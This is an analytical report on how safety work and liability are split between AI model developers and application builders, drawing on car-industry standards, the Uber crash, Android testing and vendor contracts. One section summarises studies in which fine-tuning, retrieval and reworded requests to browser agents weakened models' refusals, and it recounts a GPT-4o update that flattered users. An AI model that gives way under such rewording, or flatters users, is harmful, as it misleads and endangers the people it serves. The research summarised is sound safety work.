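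An invented variant of the shared-revenue game suggests that the form of payment alone can prevent backfiring. In this variant, costs are still quadratic, but the builder keeps all the revenue and pays the developer a flat fee equal to half of the builder's surplus. The two firms negotiate the fee after the developer has invested. Without a rule, the developer goes to 0.25 and the builder to 0.75, and the developer again earns 0.1875. With a floor of 0.70 for the builder, a developer that drops to zero earns less. The builder then has to spend 0.49 to earn 0.70, and the developer's half of what remains is 0.105, compared with the 0.1875 it still earns by staying at 0.25.

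Tsoy attributes the difference between the papers to the quadratic costs and the lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining in the earlier work. Competition is probably the least important of these, since the variant has no competition between builders and still doesn't backfire. Bargaining alone isn't enough, since the PNAS simulations include it. The timing of the bargaining seems to be what matters, because if the firms fix a revenue share before anyone invests, they can't lower a developer's share for cutting back later.

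Real payments fit neither description well. A small builder normally pays a published price without bargaining. The developer sets that price after training the model, as Tsoy assumes, but it won't lower the price for one start-up whose safety costs have risen. It would notice only if many builders bought less or moved to another model. So backfiring seems least likely where builders are large enough to negotiate or can easily switch.

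Laufer and colleagues think that competition between developers could reduce backfiring, because builders would choose a developer that had invested enough in safety. In Tsoy's sketch of a market with several developers, however, competition lowers fees but leaves safety spending unchanged. That result depends on builders finding it costly to switch. Without such costs, the developers would undercut each other until none made a profit.

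Both models still support placing some duty on the developer. In the shared-revenue example, a floor of 0.5 for the developer raises the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.75. In the 20-builder example, requiring the developer to reach n = 100 leaves safety at 12 but lowers total costs by 25. The rule would make the products safer only if it required more than n = 144, because up to that point the builders would offset the developer's extra work by doing less themselves.

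### Making the developer liable

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the accident-law argument that a party with nothing at stake will do too little and applies it to everyone from the firms that supply data to the person who approves an agent's last step. In Tsoy's main model, the developer has no liability but still has something at stake, because it earns higher fees from a safer AI model.

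In an appendix, Tsoy makes the developer liable too. If the law only moves part of the builders' existing liability to the developer, the developer raises its fee to cover the new risk, and the builders pay it because they bear less risk themselves. Everyone's profits and safety spending stay the same. Adding liability on top of what the builders already bear encourages safety work by making accidents more expensive, but also discourages it by making the whole business less profitable. Safety spending goes up if training can prevent most of the accidents, but may go down if it can't.

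In the appendix, how the loss is split doesn't matter because the developer and each builder bargain over the builder's safety spending as well as the fee, and their contract can require whatever work is worth doing. In the invented example of two firms facing one expected loss, the split decided which checks took place because each firm acted alone. A bank that buys access to a model might sign a contract like the one in the appendix. A start-up that clicks to accept standard terms doesn't, and if it can't afford to pay for the harm, the developer can't pass the loss on to it either.

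### What both models leave out

The most important simplification is that both papers add the two firms' efforts together. But as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues, the developer is better placed to deal with some risks, while others appear only in the builder's product.

Tsoy's model can represent some of this through ρ. Suppose ρ is 0.2 because the developer's data is of little use to the agencies. The developer then chooses about 2.4 units, and each builder adds almost 11. If ρ is 0.8, the developer does all the work. Tsoy also describes a version with several kinds of safety, each with its own ρ, in which the firms divide the work separately for each kind. Even that version covers only harms that either firm could reduce. Neither model covers failures that come from the way two firms' parts interact.

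The shared-revenue model also assumes that the builder can't make the product it receives less safe. Builders sometimes do, because retraining an AI model for a new task can weaken its safeguards.

Catastrophic harm is missing too. Tsoy explicitly excludes it and considers only smaller, more frequent errors. Laufer and colleagues combine all harms into one number, which affects the firms only through their revenue. A disaster that costs far more than either firm owns would not affect their decisions in proportion to its size, so neither model is a good guide to how much the firms would spend to prevent one.

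Both papers assume that firms obey the floor, but a floor could backfire more badly if firms might not comply. In the shared-revenue example, the developer still earns more on average by doing nothing as long as it thinks the builder has more than about a 52% chance of complying with the 0.49 floor. If the builder then ignores the rule and adds its usual 0.25, safety is half what it would have been with no rule. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, weak enforcement also reduces deployers' checking, in the extreme case to nothing.

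Buyers also have to notice safety, or at least its absence. In the shared-revenue model, they pay more for a safer product. If they noticed only half of each improvement, r would be 0.5, and safety without rules would fall from 0.50 to 0.25. If they noticed nothing, neither firm would invest voluntarily, so a weak rule would have no voluntary effort to reduce and could not backfire. In Tsoy's model, the builders need to know how safe the developer's model is when they negotiate the fee. Laufer points out in Fast Company Middle East that a builder can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the base model, and it's unlikely to pay extra for safety it can't see.

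### What data would tell the models apart

The clearest test would be what builders do when a developer releases a safer AI model and the rules haven't changed. In the shared-revenue model, builders keep doing the same amount of safety work, so their products gain the full improvement. In Tsoy's model, builders cut back and their products stay about as safe as before, unless the developer has already gone past the builders' safety target.

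A researcher could run the same safety tests on the old and new base models, and on a group of applications before and after they switched to the new one. The difference between an application's score and its base model's score would roughly measure what the builder had added. If that difference shrank each time the base model improved, the result would support Tsoy. The researcher would also need to know whether the application had changed in other ways, because a builder may use a safer model to take on riskier tasks, such as issuing refunds.

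Testing for backfiring is harder. It would require a new rule that applies to builders but not developers, and a measure of the developers' effort before and after it. Because a developer usually sells the same model to regulated and unregulated customers, there may be no unaffected group for comparison. A developer that makes a special version for a regulated field, such as healthcare, would be a better case to study. If the healthcare version received less safety work after hospitals' software suppliers had to meet a new standard, while the general version received as much as before, that would be good evidence that the developer was leaving the work to those suppliers.

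Backfiring is more plausible if developers receive a share of revenue agreed before training the model, and less plausible if they renegotiate fees afterwards and get more for a safer model. To find out which happens, researchers would also need to see the negotiated contracts, because a published price list doesn't show what a large customer pays or what it asked for in return.

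## Who is able to find the fault: testing across the boundary

Both game-theory models assume that a firm can make a product safer by spending more. But spending more on testing won't reveal a fault that can't appear in the test. A supplier could run a brake controller on a bench for years and never see a fault that only another company's radar triggers.

Who does the safety work depends on where faults show up. If they show up inside the core, the vendor should look for them, since it can correct them for every customer. If they show up only in the finished product, the integrator has to do the testing. Some faults can be found only by combining what the two firms know, and those will probably stay hidden unless the firms exchange information. Carmakers and their suppliers have written rules for that exchange.

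### The carmaker's agreement with its supplier

The car-electronics standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions. It grades safety requirements from A to D, where D requires the largest reduction in risk. Part 8 of the current edition (ISO, 2018) has a clause on "interfaces within distributed developments", meaning projects that several companies share.

Firms usually meet this clause with a development interface agreement. *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management* (Frese, Hatebur and colleagues, 2018) describes what the agreement contains under the standard's 2011 edition. For each safety document, the carmaker and supplier agree who is responsible for it and when they will exchange it. They also agree whether the supplier hands it over or only shows it on site, and how closely the carmaker reviews it, from a spot check to formal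 approval.

The carmaker also appoints a team to assess the supplier's safety work. The supplier has to give the team access to the relevant information and tools. The team then recommends accepting the component, accepting it with conditions, or rejecting it.

The standard doesn't prescribe who does which technical task, so the firms have to settle that for each project. Frese, who works at Ford, and colleagues give the example of a driver-assistance system whose camera, radar, brakes and engine controls come from several suppliers. Each supplier has its own schedule, and none can finish its safety requirements until the carmaker has set the safety goals for the whole system. People knew about some of these dependencies but had not previously written them down.

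Frese and colleagues recommend that the carmaker compare each of its technical safety requirements with the supplier's version, to check that the supplier understood it. Spot checks can be enough for the more detailed software and hardware requirements that sit under these. So even a careful carmaker relies on the supplier for most of the testing inside the part, and mainly checks that the supplier tested for the right things. The German car industry association (VDA) has a similar scheme for protection against hackers in its *Specification of responsibilities in the Cyber Security Interface Agreement* (2021), which uses a table to assign each firm its role.

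### A part for a car its maker has not seen

Many suppliers can't sign such an agreement before they start, because they are designing for customers they don't have yet. A chipmaker, for example, may sell the same processor to dozens of firms. ISO 26262 lets it develop the processor as a "safety element out of context", which means basing the design on assumptions about a car it has not seen.

The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German electronics industry association, explains how this works for software. The supplier assumes what safety requirements the car will have and what conditions the buyer will provide, checks its software against those assumptions, and lists them in a safety manual. The buyer must make sure that the assumed requirements match the real ones and that its own system meets the conditions. If not, the buyer has to add protection or choose another part. ZVEI warns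 that buyers can easily underestimate this work.

Microchip's safety manual for some of its chips requires a customer that doesn't meet one of the manual's assumptions to show that an alternative works about as well, or that the assumption is irrelevant to its product. If it can't show either, the customer must estimate how much more often the chip will fail. If it does none of these, Microchip's own failure analysis is not valid.

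A steering lock is a good example, although ZVEI uses it to explain a different kind of analysis. Suppose a supplier sells the lock's software to several carmakers. The software must never lock the steering while the car is moving. It receives the car's speed from another control unit over the internal network, and it acts on a request to lock only if that speed is zero. A stray request is therefore harmless as long as the reported speed is correct.

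The danger is that the software reads a speed of zero while the car is moving. The supplier can prevent some cases by making the software accept a zero only if the message arrived complete and undamaged. But an undamaged message can still contain the wrong speed, so the supplier has to assume that the carmaker will provide a speed signal that meets grade D, and state that assumption in the manual.

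Suppose a car calculates its speed only from how fast the wheels turn. If the wheels lock on ice, the car slides while the speed signal reads zero. The software accepts that reading, so a stray request would lock the steering during the slide. The supplier's bench tests would not reveal this if they used correct speeds. The carmaker might drive test cars for years without a stray request arriving during such a slide. But an engineer who read the assumption and asked how this car measures speed could find the problem in an afternoon, and could add a second measurement that doesn't depend on the wheels.

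General-purpose software is harder to fit into this system. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) examines Jailhouse, a program that lets several systems share one processor but was not written for cars. Carmakers might be able to use it as a safety element out of context, but according to the paper, certification would be far from complete. If the assumptions don't fit the new setting, someone also has to analyse the consequences.

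A car can also be dangerous when nothing malfunctions, for example if a camera fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual position. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers this and allows the same approach. As *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains, the supplier documents the conditions that make its component perform badly, and the carmaker checks the supplier's assumptions in the whole vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI components. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to software that estimates a battery's charge, while the complete system stays under ISO 26262.

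### What Uber switched off

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its experimental driving system, so Uber was the integrator and Volvo its supplier. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the case in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

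Volvo had fitted the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could respond to pedestrians. Uber's design switched them both off whenever Uber's system was driving, and Volvo had enabled Uber to do this. The companies gave two reasons. Their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and Volvo's brake module could not prioritize one command if both systems sent it braking commands. Neither problem would have appeared in a test of one company's system alone.

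Uber's system did not fully replace what Uber had switched off. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict where she was going. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of a false alarm. It still didn't brake hard after that, because hard braking could no longer prevent the collision and Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to reduce the impact.

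Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to step in, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors.

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their drivers had sometimes met people crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet the software didn't account for pedestrians doing that. An integrator can find such a fault by testing the whole product, but only if someone looks for it.

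The NTSB concluded only that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, which seems right. Volvo simulated 20 variations of how the pedestrian might have walked. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The car had also approached at about 45 mph, and the system could respond to pedestrians only up to 43 mph. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the situation on a closed course at the correct speed, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

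By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. Volvo's safety systems then stayed on while Uber's software drove. The incompatibility could be fixed within months, so it had never been a good reason to go without emergency braking for long.

### Tests that every Android phone must pass

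Google instead writes the tests and has handset makers run them. A maker that wants the Play Store and Google's other apps on its phones must first show that its version of Android meets Google's published compatibility requirements.

The main set of tests, the Compatibility Test Suite, runs automatically on a finished phone. It checks, for example, that Android's permissions work as app developers expect. A Vendor Test Suite covers the kernel and the code that connects Android to the hardware, and a Security Test Suite checks for known flaws that patches should have closed. Phone makers send Google the results and the phone's system software, which Google scans for harmful apps added before the sale. Google reported that this scan stopped 242 versions of system software in 2018, its first year.

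This division of work makes sense for faults that could occur on any phone. Google knows what Android should do, the maker has the phone, and a small maker doesn't have to invent its own tests. But passing these tests doesn't prove that a phone is fully patched. Security Research Labs found patches missing from phones already on sale.

The tests are also poor at finding mistakes in whatever a maker has added. In 2020 Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero described a flaw in the kernel of Samsung's Galaxy A50. Samsung had added a security feature to make attacks harder, but the feature had a memory bug that an attacker might exploit. Google couldn't have written a test for a fault in code that existed only on Samsung's phones. Horn argued that makers should avoid changing the kernel this way and should get their changes into the shared version of Linux, where more people would review them.

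So the integrator can make the core less safe while trying to improve it. Samsung's engineers were probably the only people who could have found this flaw before the phone went on sale.

### From the model to the chatbot

An AI model usually changes much more than a phone's kernel does between the core vendor's tests and the customer's use. The travel agency adds its own instructions and booking data, and it may also filter the answers or train the model further on old customer conversations. The developer tested the model without these particular changes.

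Neumann and Singh describe how such additions can combine in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. They presented the paper at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). In their example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. From all these messages, an outside AI service wrongly identifies a crisis. The model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the company files a formal report about a stressful moment. A test of the model alone would find nothing wrong, since its reply fitted the information it received.

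Neumann and Singh reviewed how people test language models and found that most model tests examine one component at a time. Application tests mostly don't examine the components inside, so they may show that the chatbot overreacts without showing why. That may be enough for a company deciding whether to buy the chatbot, but not for the firms that have to repair it, because the database, the outside service and the model may each have a different owner.

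Their paper is conceptual and has no experiments, but other researchers have measured what some of these additions do.

Further training is the best-known case. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained two models on Alpaca, a popular collection of ordinary instructions and answers. After the training, the share of 330 harmful requests that produced harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small version of Meta's Llama 2. The training data were meant to be harmless, so a builder could weaken a model's safety in the same way without noticing.

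Retrieval, which gives the model documents to answer from, can have a similar effect. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked 11 models more than 5,000 harmful questions, with and without retrieved documents. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without documents and 9.2% with them. Even safe documents could lead a safe model to give unsafe answers. This is a problem for builders, many of whom add retrieval to make their products more reliable.

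Giving a model tools can also weaken its refusals. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) found that models which refused harmful requests in a chat often attempted them when they controlled a web browser. After people reworded the requests, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, and one built on OpenAI's o1-preview attempted 63.

All these models are old, and current ones may lose less of their safety training. The experiments also measured test responses, few of which would have led to actual harm. But a builder could learn very little about the product from a score of 0.3% for the model alone, since that score was compatible with 9.2% in one experiment and 16.1% in another. A builder could also overestimate the product's risk from the model's score, since a chatbot with a good filter and no access to payments may be much safer than its model.

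Additions can also make a model more capable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on techniques that improve a model after its main training. Most of these techniques raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer that checks whether its model could help with a cyberattack may therefore be testing a weaker system than the one a customer later builds. The paper also notes that verifiable cases of real harm from such modifications are surprisingly scarce, though it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

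A company that owns both layers can still miss a fault until its customers find it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that the results of its automatic tests and a small trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

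Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* reports that experts at a 2024 workshop on models that anyone can download gave the main responsibility for safety evaluations to the model's provider, and a secondary role to firms that adapt the model or build applications. This division suits dangers that are the same everywhere, such as help with weapons. It works less well when a builder trains the model further, because the provider may never learn that the model has changed and needs testing again. EU law treats a firm that makes large enough changes to a model as the provider of a new one, but most builders' changes are too small for that.

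Model developers could copy Google and give builders a standard set of safety tests to run on the finished application. A builder would then at least notice if its own training had weakened the model's refusals. Developers already publish tools for writing such tests, but they generally don't make builders pass any before launch.

### What the builder gets to know

The table compares what a carmaker can expect from a supplier under ISO 26262 with what an application builder usually gets when it uses a model over the internet.

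| What the integrator needs | Carmaker | Application builder |
|---|---|---|
| A list of who does which safety task | The development interface agreement | Usually none for its particular product |
| The conditions under which the supplier's tests hold | Assumptions in a safety manual | Usage policies and general advice, seldom precise enough to check |
| Test evidence | Safety documents for the part, some of which the carmaker reviews on site | A system card for the model, the same for every customer |
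| Access for testers | An assessment team sees relevant information and tools | The builder can test the model's answers but can't inspect the model |
| Warning of changes | A formal process for managing changes | Fixed versions, and notice before the developer withdraws one |

System cards contain much more about testing than most software companies publish. The travel agency can learn from a system card how often the model refused harmful requests in the developer's tests, but not how often it will refuse once the agency adds its instructions and documents. The agency's customers may find out even less, since the AI Agent Index found no published results of internal safety tests for most agents.

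A small change to a model can break a product built on it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version put formatting marks around the code. Someone reading the answer would hardly notice the marks, but a product that ran the code automatically would stop working. Anthropic promises builders that stay on a fixed version at least 60 days' notice before withdrawing it, which is enough time to repeat a set of tests if they have one.

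Each firm holds only part of the logs, the records of what the system did. If the chatbot sends a refund to the wrong person, the agency can see the customer's message, the documents the agency supplied and the refund command. The developer may have a record of what its filters did. OpenAI's reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI has shown builders a summary of that work but withheld the full text. The agency may therefore be unable to find out why the refund went to the wrong person.

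EU law already requires some of this exchange. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must give builders enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. The Act's list of minimum contents includes the model's intended tasks, the inputs it accepts and how to integrate it, but not safety test results. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to give builders further necessary information on request, normally within 14 days.

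The closest legal equivalent to the carmakers' agreement is Article 25(4) of the same Act. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the law, but it doesn't have to list every safety task and name the firm responsible. The travel agency's chatbot would not normally count as high-risk, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for managing AI, applies more widely. It requires organisations to allocate responsibilities between themselves, their suppliers and their customers, but lets them decide how.

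A separate agreement for every product would be impractical. Williams and colleagues report that the number of organisations using Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023.

The safety element out of context is probably the better model for AI, because the supplier writes down its assumptions once and each customer checks them. A developer could state that the model's refusal rates hold only if nobody has trained it further, or that a product that can make payments must ask the user to confirm each one. But developers don't know all the conditions that matter. Volvo and Uber knew before the crash that their radars might interfere with each other, whereas An and colleagues had to ask thousands of questions to discover that harmless documents can make a model less safe.

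## What the contracts say about who pays

A core vendor and an integrator can agree in advance, in their contract, which of them will pay for faults that get past every test. The firm that expects to pay then has a reason to prevent those faults before they cause an accident.

Contracts divide the costs of safety between the firms mainly through four kinds of term. An indemnity is one firm's promise to cover the other's losses from specified claims. A liability cap limits how much one firm can recover from the other. A contract can also require safety practices, such as particular tests or a check by a human, and it can let either firm stop doing business with the other.

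### How each term changes the incentives

In the invented example, a vendor and an integrator face a single expected loss. The vendor can spend €4 million on checks that make a €100 million fault seven percentage points less likely. The integrator also has worthwhile checks it can run.

Under a full indemnity from the vendor, the vendor bears the whole loss, so only the vendor runs its checks. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at €50 million, each firm bears half the loss and neither runs its checks, as with any even split in that example.

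A condition on the indemnity can solve this, much as the negligence rule can. If the vendor covers the whole loss only when the integrator has run its own checks, both firms have a reason to check. This has the same weakness as the negligence rule, because the vendor needs some way to verify what the integrator did.

An integrator can threaten to take its business elsewhere without going to court, but the threat is only as strong as the business at stake. If the integrator would discover skipped checks only when they led to a fault, the checks would be worth their cost to the vendor only if it stood to lose about €57 million in future profit. If the integrator inspects the vendor's work and has an even chance of noticing skipped checks, €8 million is enough. The right to leave therefore works much better for an integrator that can see what its vendor is doing.

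### How carmakers bill their suppliers

*Upstream Relationships in the Automotive Industry* (Mueller, Stahl and Wachtler, 2008) reports interviews from 2005 and 2006 with managers at 15 suppliers and three carmakers in Germany. Production contracts typically set a maximum failure rate, in parts per million, and the damages a supplier owed when it was clearly responsible for failed parts. In most cases the firms could trace a failure to one part, and the carmaker billed the supplier for the direct cost. The carmaker bore the damage to its own reputation, which could be many times larger than the direct cost.

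The contracts were usually unclear about who would pay when a failure spread from one part to another. A cheap rubber sealing ring, for example, can destroy an engine when it fails. The firms had agreed who would pay for the faults that were easiest to trace, but left open many of those that spread from one company's part to another's.

No interviewee reported going to court over a contract, and several suppliers thought contracts were generally unimportant. Both sides cared more about the next order. A carmaker typically launches a new model every year, and one supplier may have parts in several of them, so the supplier always has business to lose. The supplier can retaliate against the carmaker by keeping its newest technology for other customers. The firms also saw much of each other's work. All seven respondents who answered a question about this had engineers living at the partner's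 site during development.

Carmakers used the same power to push prices down. Production contracts were normally based on the supplier's costs falling by 3% to 5% a year, and carmakers often made a new contract conditional on an extra price cut in an old one. Mueller and colleagues warn that this pressure on prices weakens the supplier's incentive to invest in development. It could easily reduce testing too, because the carmaker notices a lower price immediately but may not notice weaker development until the part fails years later.

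The interviews are 20 years old, and only a third of the suppliers the researchers approached took part. German firms do sometimes fight over a recall, as BMW and Continental have since done. But the general findings are consistent with the best-documented American case.

### GM, LG and the Chevrolet Bolt

The Bolt was an electric car that GM built with batteries from the Korean group LG. In July 2021 GM recalled the 2017 to 2019 models because two manufacturing defects in the same battery cell could cause a fire, and it set aside $812 million. After investigating LG's manufacturing and taking battery packs apart, GM concluded that more cars were at risk. In August it extended the recall to every Bolt up to the 2022 model year, which added $1.2 billion.

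LG agreed in October 2021 to reimburse GM for the costs of the Bolt EV recall. GM expected to recover $1.9 billion of the $2.0 billion in charges, according to its announcement, *General Motors, LG Electronics Reach Agreement on Bolt EV Recall Costs* (2021).

LG, whose manufacturing caused the defect, paid about 95% of the recall bill. But it agreed to pay after the fires, so the payment could have encouraged prevention only if LG had expected it while making the cells. LG also had plenty of future business with GM to protect. The two firms were building battery factories through a joint venture, Ultium Cells. At the end of 2021, GM had promised the venture a further $1.2 billion in capital.

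GM still bore some of the cost. It stopped making the Bolt for months and reported in its annual filing for 2021 that owners in the United States and Canada had brought class actions against it over the batteries.

The same filing gives GM's total warranty and recall costs, and what it expected to recover from suppliers.

| Year | New warranty and recall costs ($ million) | Recoveries from suppliers ($ million) | Share recovered |
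|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,746 | 433 | 16% |
| 2020 | 3,401 | 322 | 9% |
| 2021 | 4,485 | 2,175 | 48% |

Without the Bolt, the share for 2021 would have been about 11%. In an ordinary year, then, GM pays most of these costs itself. The 11% seems low, since Ford once estimated that 76% of its quality problems came from first-tier suppliers (Chao 2007, *External Quality Cost Sharing Contracts in Supply Chains*). The two figures come from different companies almost 20 years apart, and a carmaker may recover some money by paying suppliers lower prices, which this table wouldn't show. Even so, suppliers probably don't always pay the full cost of the faults they cause, which weakens their incentive to prevent them.

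The 2020 figures include $1.1 billion that GM set aside to replace airbag inflators made by Takata, which had gone bankrupt in 2017. GM still had a duty to carry out the recall, and a supplier that has promised to pay can pay only what it can afford.

### Why the firm at fault shouldn't always pay everything

*Quality Improvement Incentives and Product Recall Cost Sharing Contracts* (Chao, Iravani and Savaskan, 2009) finds that charging the cost of every recall to the firm that caused it isn't the best rule, even if investigators can always identify the faulty part.

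In their model, a manufacturer and a supplier each make one component, and the product fails if either component does. Both can spend money beforehand on finding design flaws, but neither can see how much the other spends. The study compares two contracts. Under the first, the firms investigate every recall, and the one at fault pays a larger share of the cost. Under the second, they investigate only if the product fails before an agreed date, in which case the firm at fault pays the full cost. They split the cost of later recalls in fixed proportions, regardless of fault.

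Both contracts can lead the two firms to do the amount of safety work that is best for them jointly. The second leaves them with more profit, because they pay for fewer investigations.

An invented example shows why full blame can go wrong. Suppose each firm's part has a 50% chance of developing a design fault, a recall costs €100 million, and the firms replace both parts at the first recall, so there is never a second one. The chance of a recall is 75%, and each firm causes half of the recalls. If the supplier removed its fault, the chance would fall to 50%, so the work is worth €25 million to the two firms together. The table shows what it is worth to the supplier alone, in millions of euros.

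| Who pays for a recall | Supplier's expected bill without the work | With the work | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half each | 37.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Firm at fault pays all | 37.5 | 0 | 37.5 |
| Firm at fault pays 75% | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25 |

With an even split, the supplier would do too little. If the firm at fault pays everything, the supplier might spend €30 million on work that saves only €25 million, because the carmaker's part will sometimes fail and cause a recall anyway. In this example, a 75% share is exactly right.

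The model assumes that only one firm is at fault for each failure, so it doesn't cover faults like the interference between Uber's and Volvo's radars. But it draws attention to the cost of finding out what went wrong. Chao describes a recall of 205,000 laptop batteries that Sanyo had made for Lenovo. Neither company knew at the time why the batteries overheated, and they investigated in detail only when Lenovo wanted Sanyo to share the $17 million cost. Without a reason to divide the bill, they might have replaced the batteries without finding the cause.

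In the basic version of the model, each firm also knows how reliable the other's part was initially. If the manufacturer doesn't know this, it can offer the supplier several contracts and learn something from the supplier's choice. Chao and colleagues find that such a menu lowers the manufacturer's costs and improves the product. But a later paper, *Managing Quality Risk in a Decentralized Supply Chain*, finds that contracts alone align the two firms' efforts only under certain conditions. The paper also finds that requiring recall insurance as well can improve the supplier's components, and such insurance might have helped GM with Takata.

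### Google's licence for handset makers

Google has a stronger position than most suppliers because it can withhold its apps from a phone. Bayton's *Certifying Android devices* (2024) explains that anyone can build an Android phone, but only a company that has signed an agreement with Google can get the apps and submit phones to the laboratories that approve them.

In October 2018 the technology site The Verge obtained one of these confidential agreements, and Slashdot's *Google Now Requires Partner OEMs To Offer Two Years of Security Updates* reproduced part of its report. The agreement required the maker to provide security updates for at least two years, with at least four in the first year and no fixed number in the second. It covered any model launched after 31 January 2018 that more than 100,000 people had activated. The requirement applied to 75% of a maker's covered models from July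 2018 and to all of them from January 2019.

The maker also could not leave a known vulnerability unpatched for more than 90 days. 9to5Google's *Google’s Android OEM agreement requires 4 security updates in first year* covered the same deadline. A maker that broke these rules risked losing Google's approval for its later phones. The Hacker News called the leaked copy unverified, but a Google spokesperson described the 90-day rule to the press as "a minimum security hygiene requirement". The copy formally covered only Europe, although Android Authority thought the rules elsewhere were probably similar or stricter.

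The reported terms require measures to prevent phones from being hacked, and the handset maker pays for those measures. The terms don't move the cost of a hacked phone from one firm to another. Google gets a safer Android, and the maker can keep selling phones with the Play Store.

The penalty may be too large for Google to use. Few people in Europe would buy a phone without the Play Store, so refusing Samsung's next model would badly hurt Samsung, but Google would also lose millions of users. Regulators might also object, since the European Commission had fined Google €4.34 billion that July over how it licensed Android. TechTarget's *Google sets Android security updates rules but enforcement is unclear* expressed doubt that Google would follow through. The threat is more believable against a small maker whose loss would do Google little harm.

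There are signs that the licence helped. About two years later, Google reported that makers were publishing updates within 90 days for around 80% of more than 800 widely used models, according to Bayton's *I made a bet with Google (and lost)* (2022). Samsung's average delays were well under 90 days, though a few of its phones waited far longer. Google was also making updates easier at the same time, so it is hard to credit the licence alone.

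Google doesn't publish its current agreements, and its rules haven't always become stricter. It once required three years of updates for phones it recommended to businesses, but Bayton reports that Google dropped the requirement and asked makers to disclose their update plans instead.

European law now requires more than the 2018 licence did. Since June 2025, EU ecodesign rules have required makers to keep free updates available for at least five years after they stop selling a model, or about seven years from launch if the phone is on sale for two. But makers have up to four months to pass on a security fix, which is longer than Google's 90 days. The rules are also worded to apply to makers that provide updates, so a maker could argue that it may choose to provide none. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, should close that gap. From December 2027 it will require makers of most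 connected products to fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and to check the components they buy from others.

### What model developers promise their customers

In 2023 model developers began offering businesses protection against copyright claims. Anthropic joined late that year, after OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, IBM and others, according to the law firm Proskauer. Users of free versions generally don't get this protection.

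OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) indemnify customers against claims that their use of the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, describes a similar promise in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses that build on Claude. The table compares these with Google Cloud's terms. OpenAI's indemnity is from November 2026, and the other entries are from standard terms and usage policies in force in 2025.

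| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property, for listed AI services |
| Injuries, or losses from a wrong answer | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cap on most other claims | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Examples of safety duties on the customer | A licensed professional's involvement in tailored legal or medical advice | Professional review in high-risk consumer uses, and telling users that they are dealing with AI | Human supervision of automated decisions in high-risk areas |
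| Does the indemnity depend on safeguards? | Yes, the customer must not disable or ignore relevant safety features | Indirectly, because the customer must follow the usage policy | Yes, the customer must not disable or bypass filters and similar tools |

In return, customers agree to cover some claims themselves. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer covers claims that arise from the data it puts into the model or from breaking Anthropic's policies, as ConductAtlas explains. Google asks customers to cover claims about their own applications.

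Suppose the travel agency pays a developer €20,000 a year, and a flaw in the model leads the chatbot to send €300,000 in refunds to strangers. The agency could recover at most €20,000, and it might recover nothing. Developers generally don't promise that a model's answers will be correct, so it could be hard to show that the developer had broken the contract.

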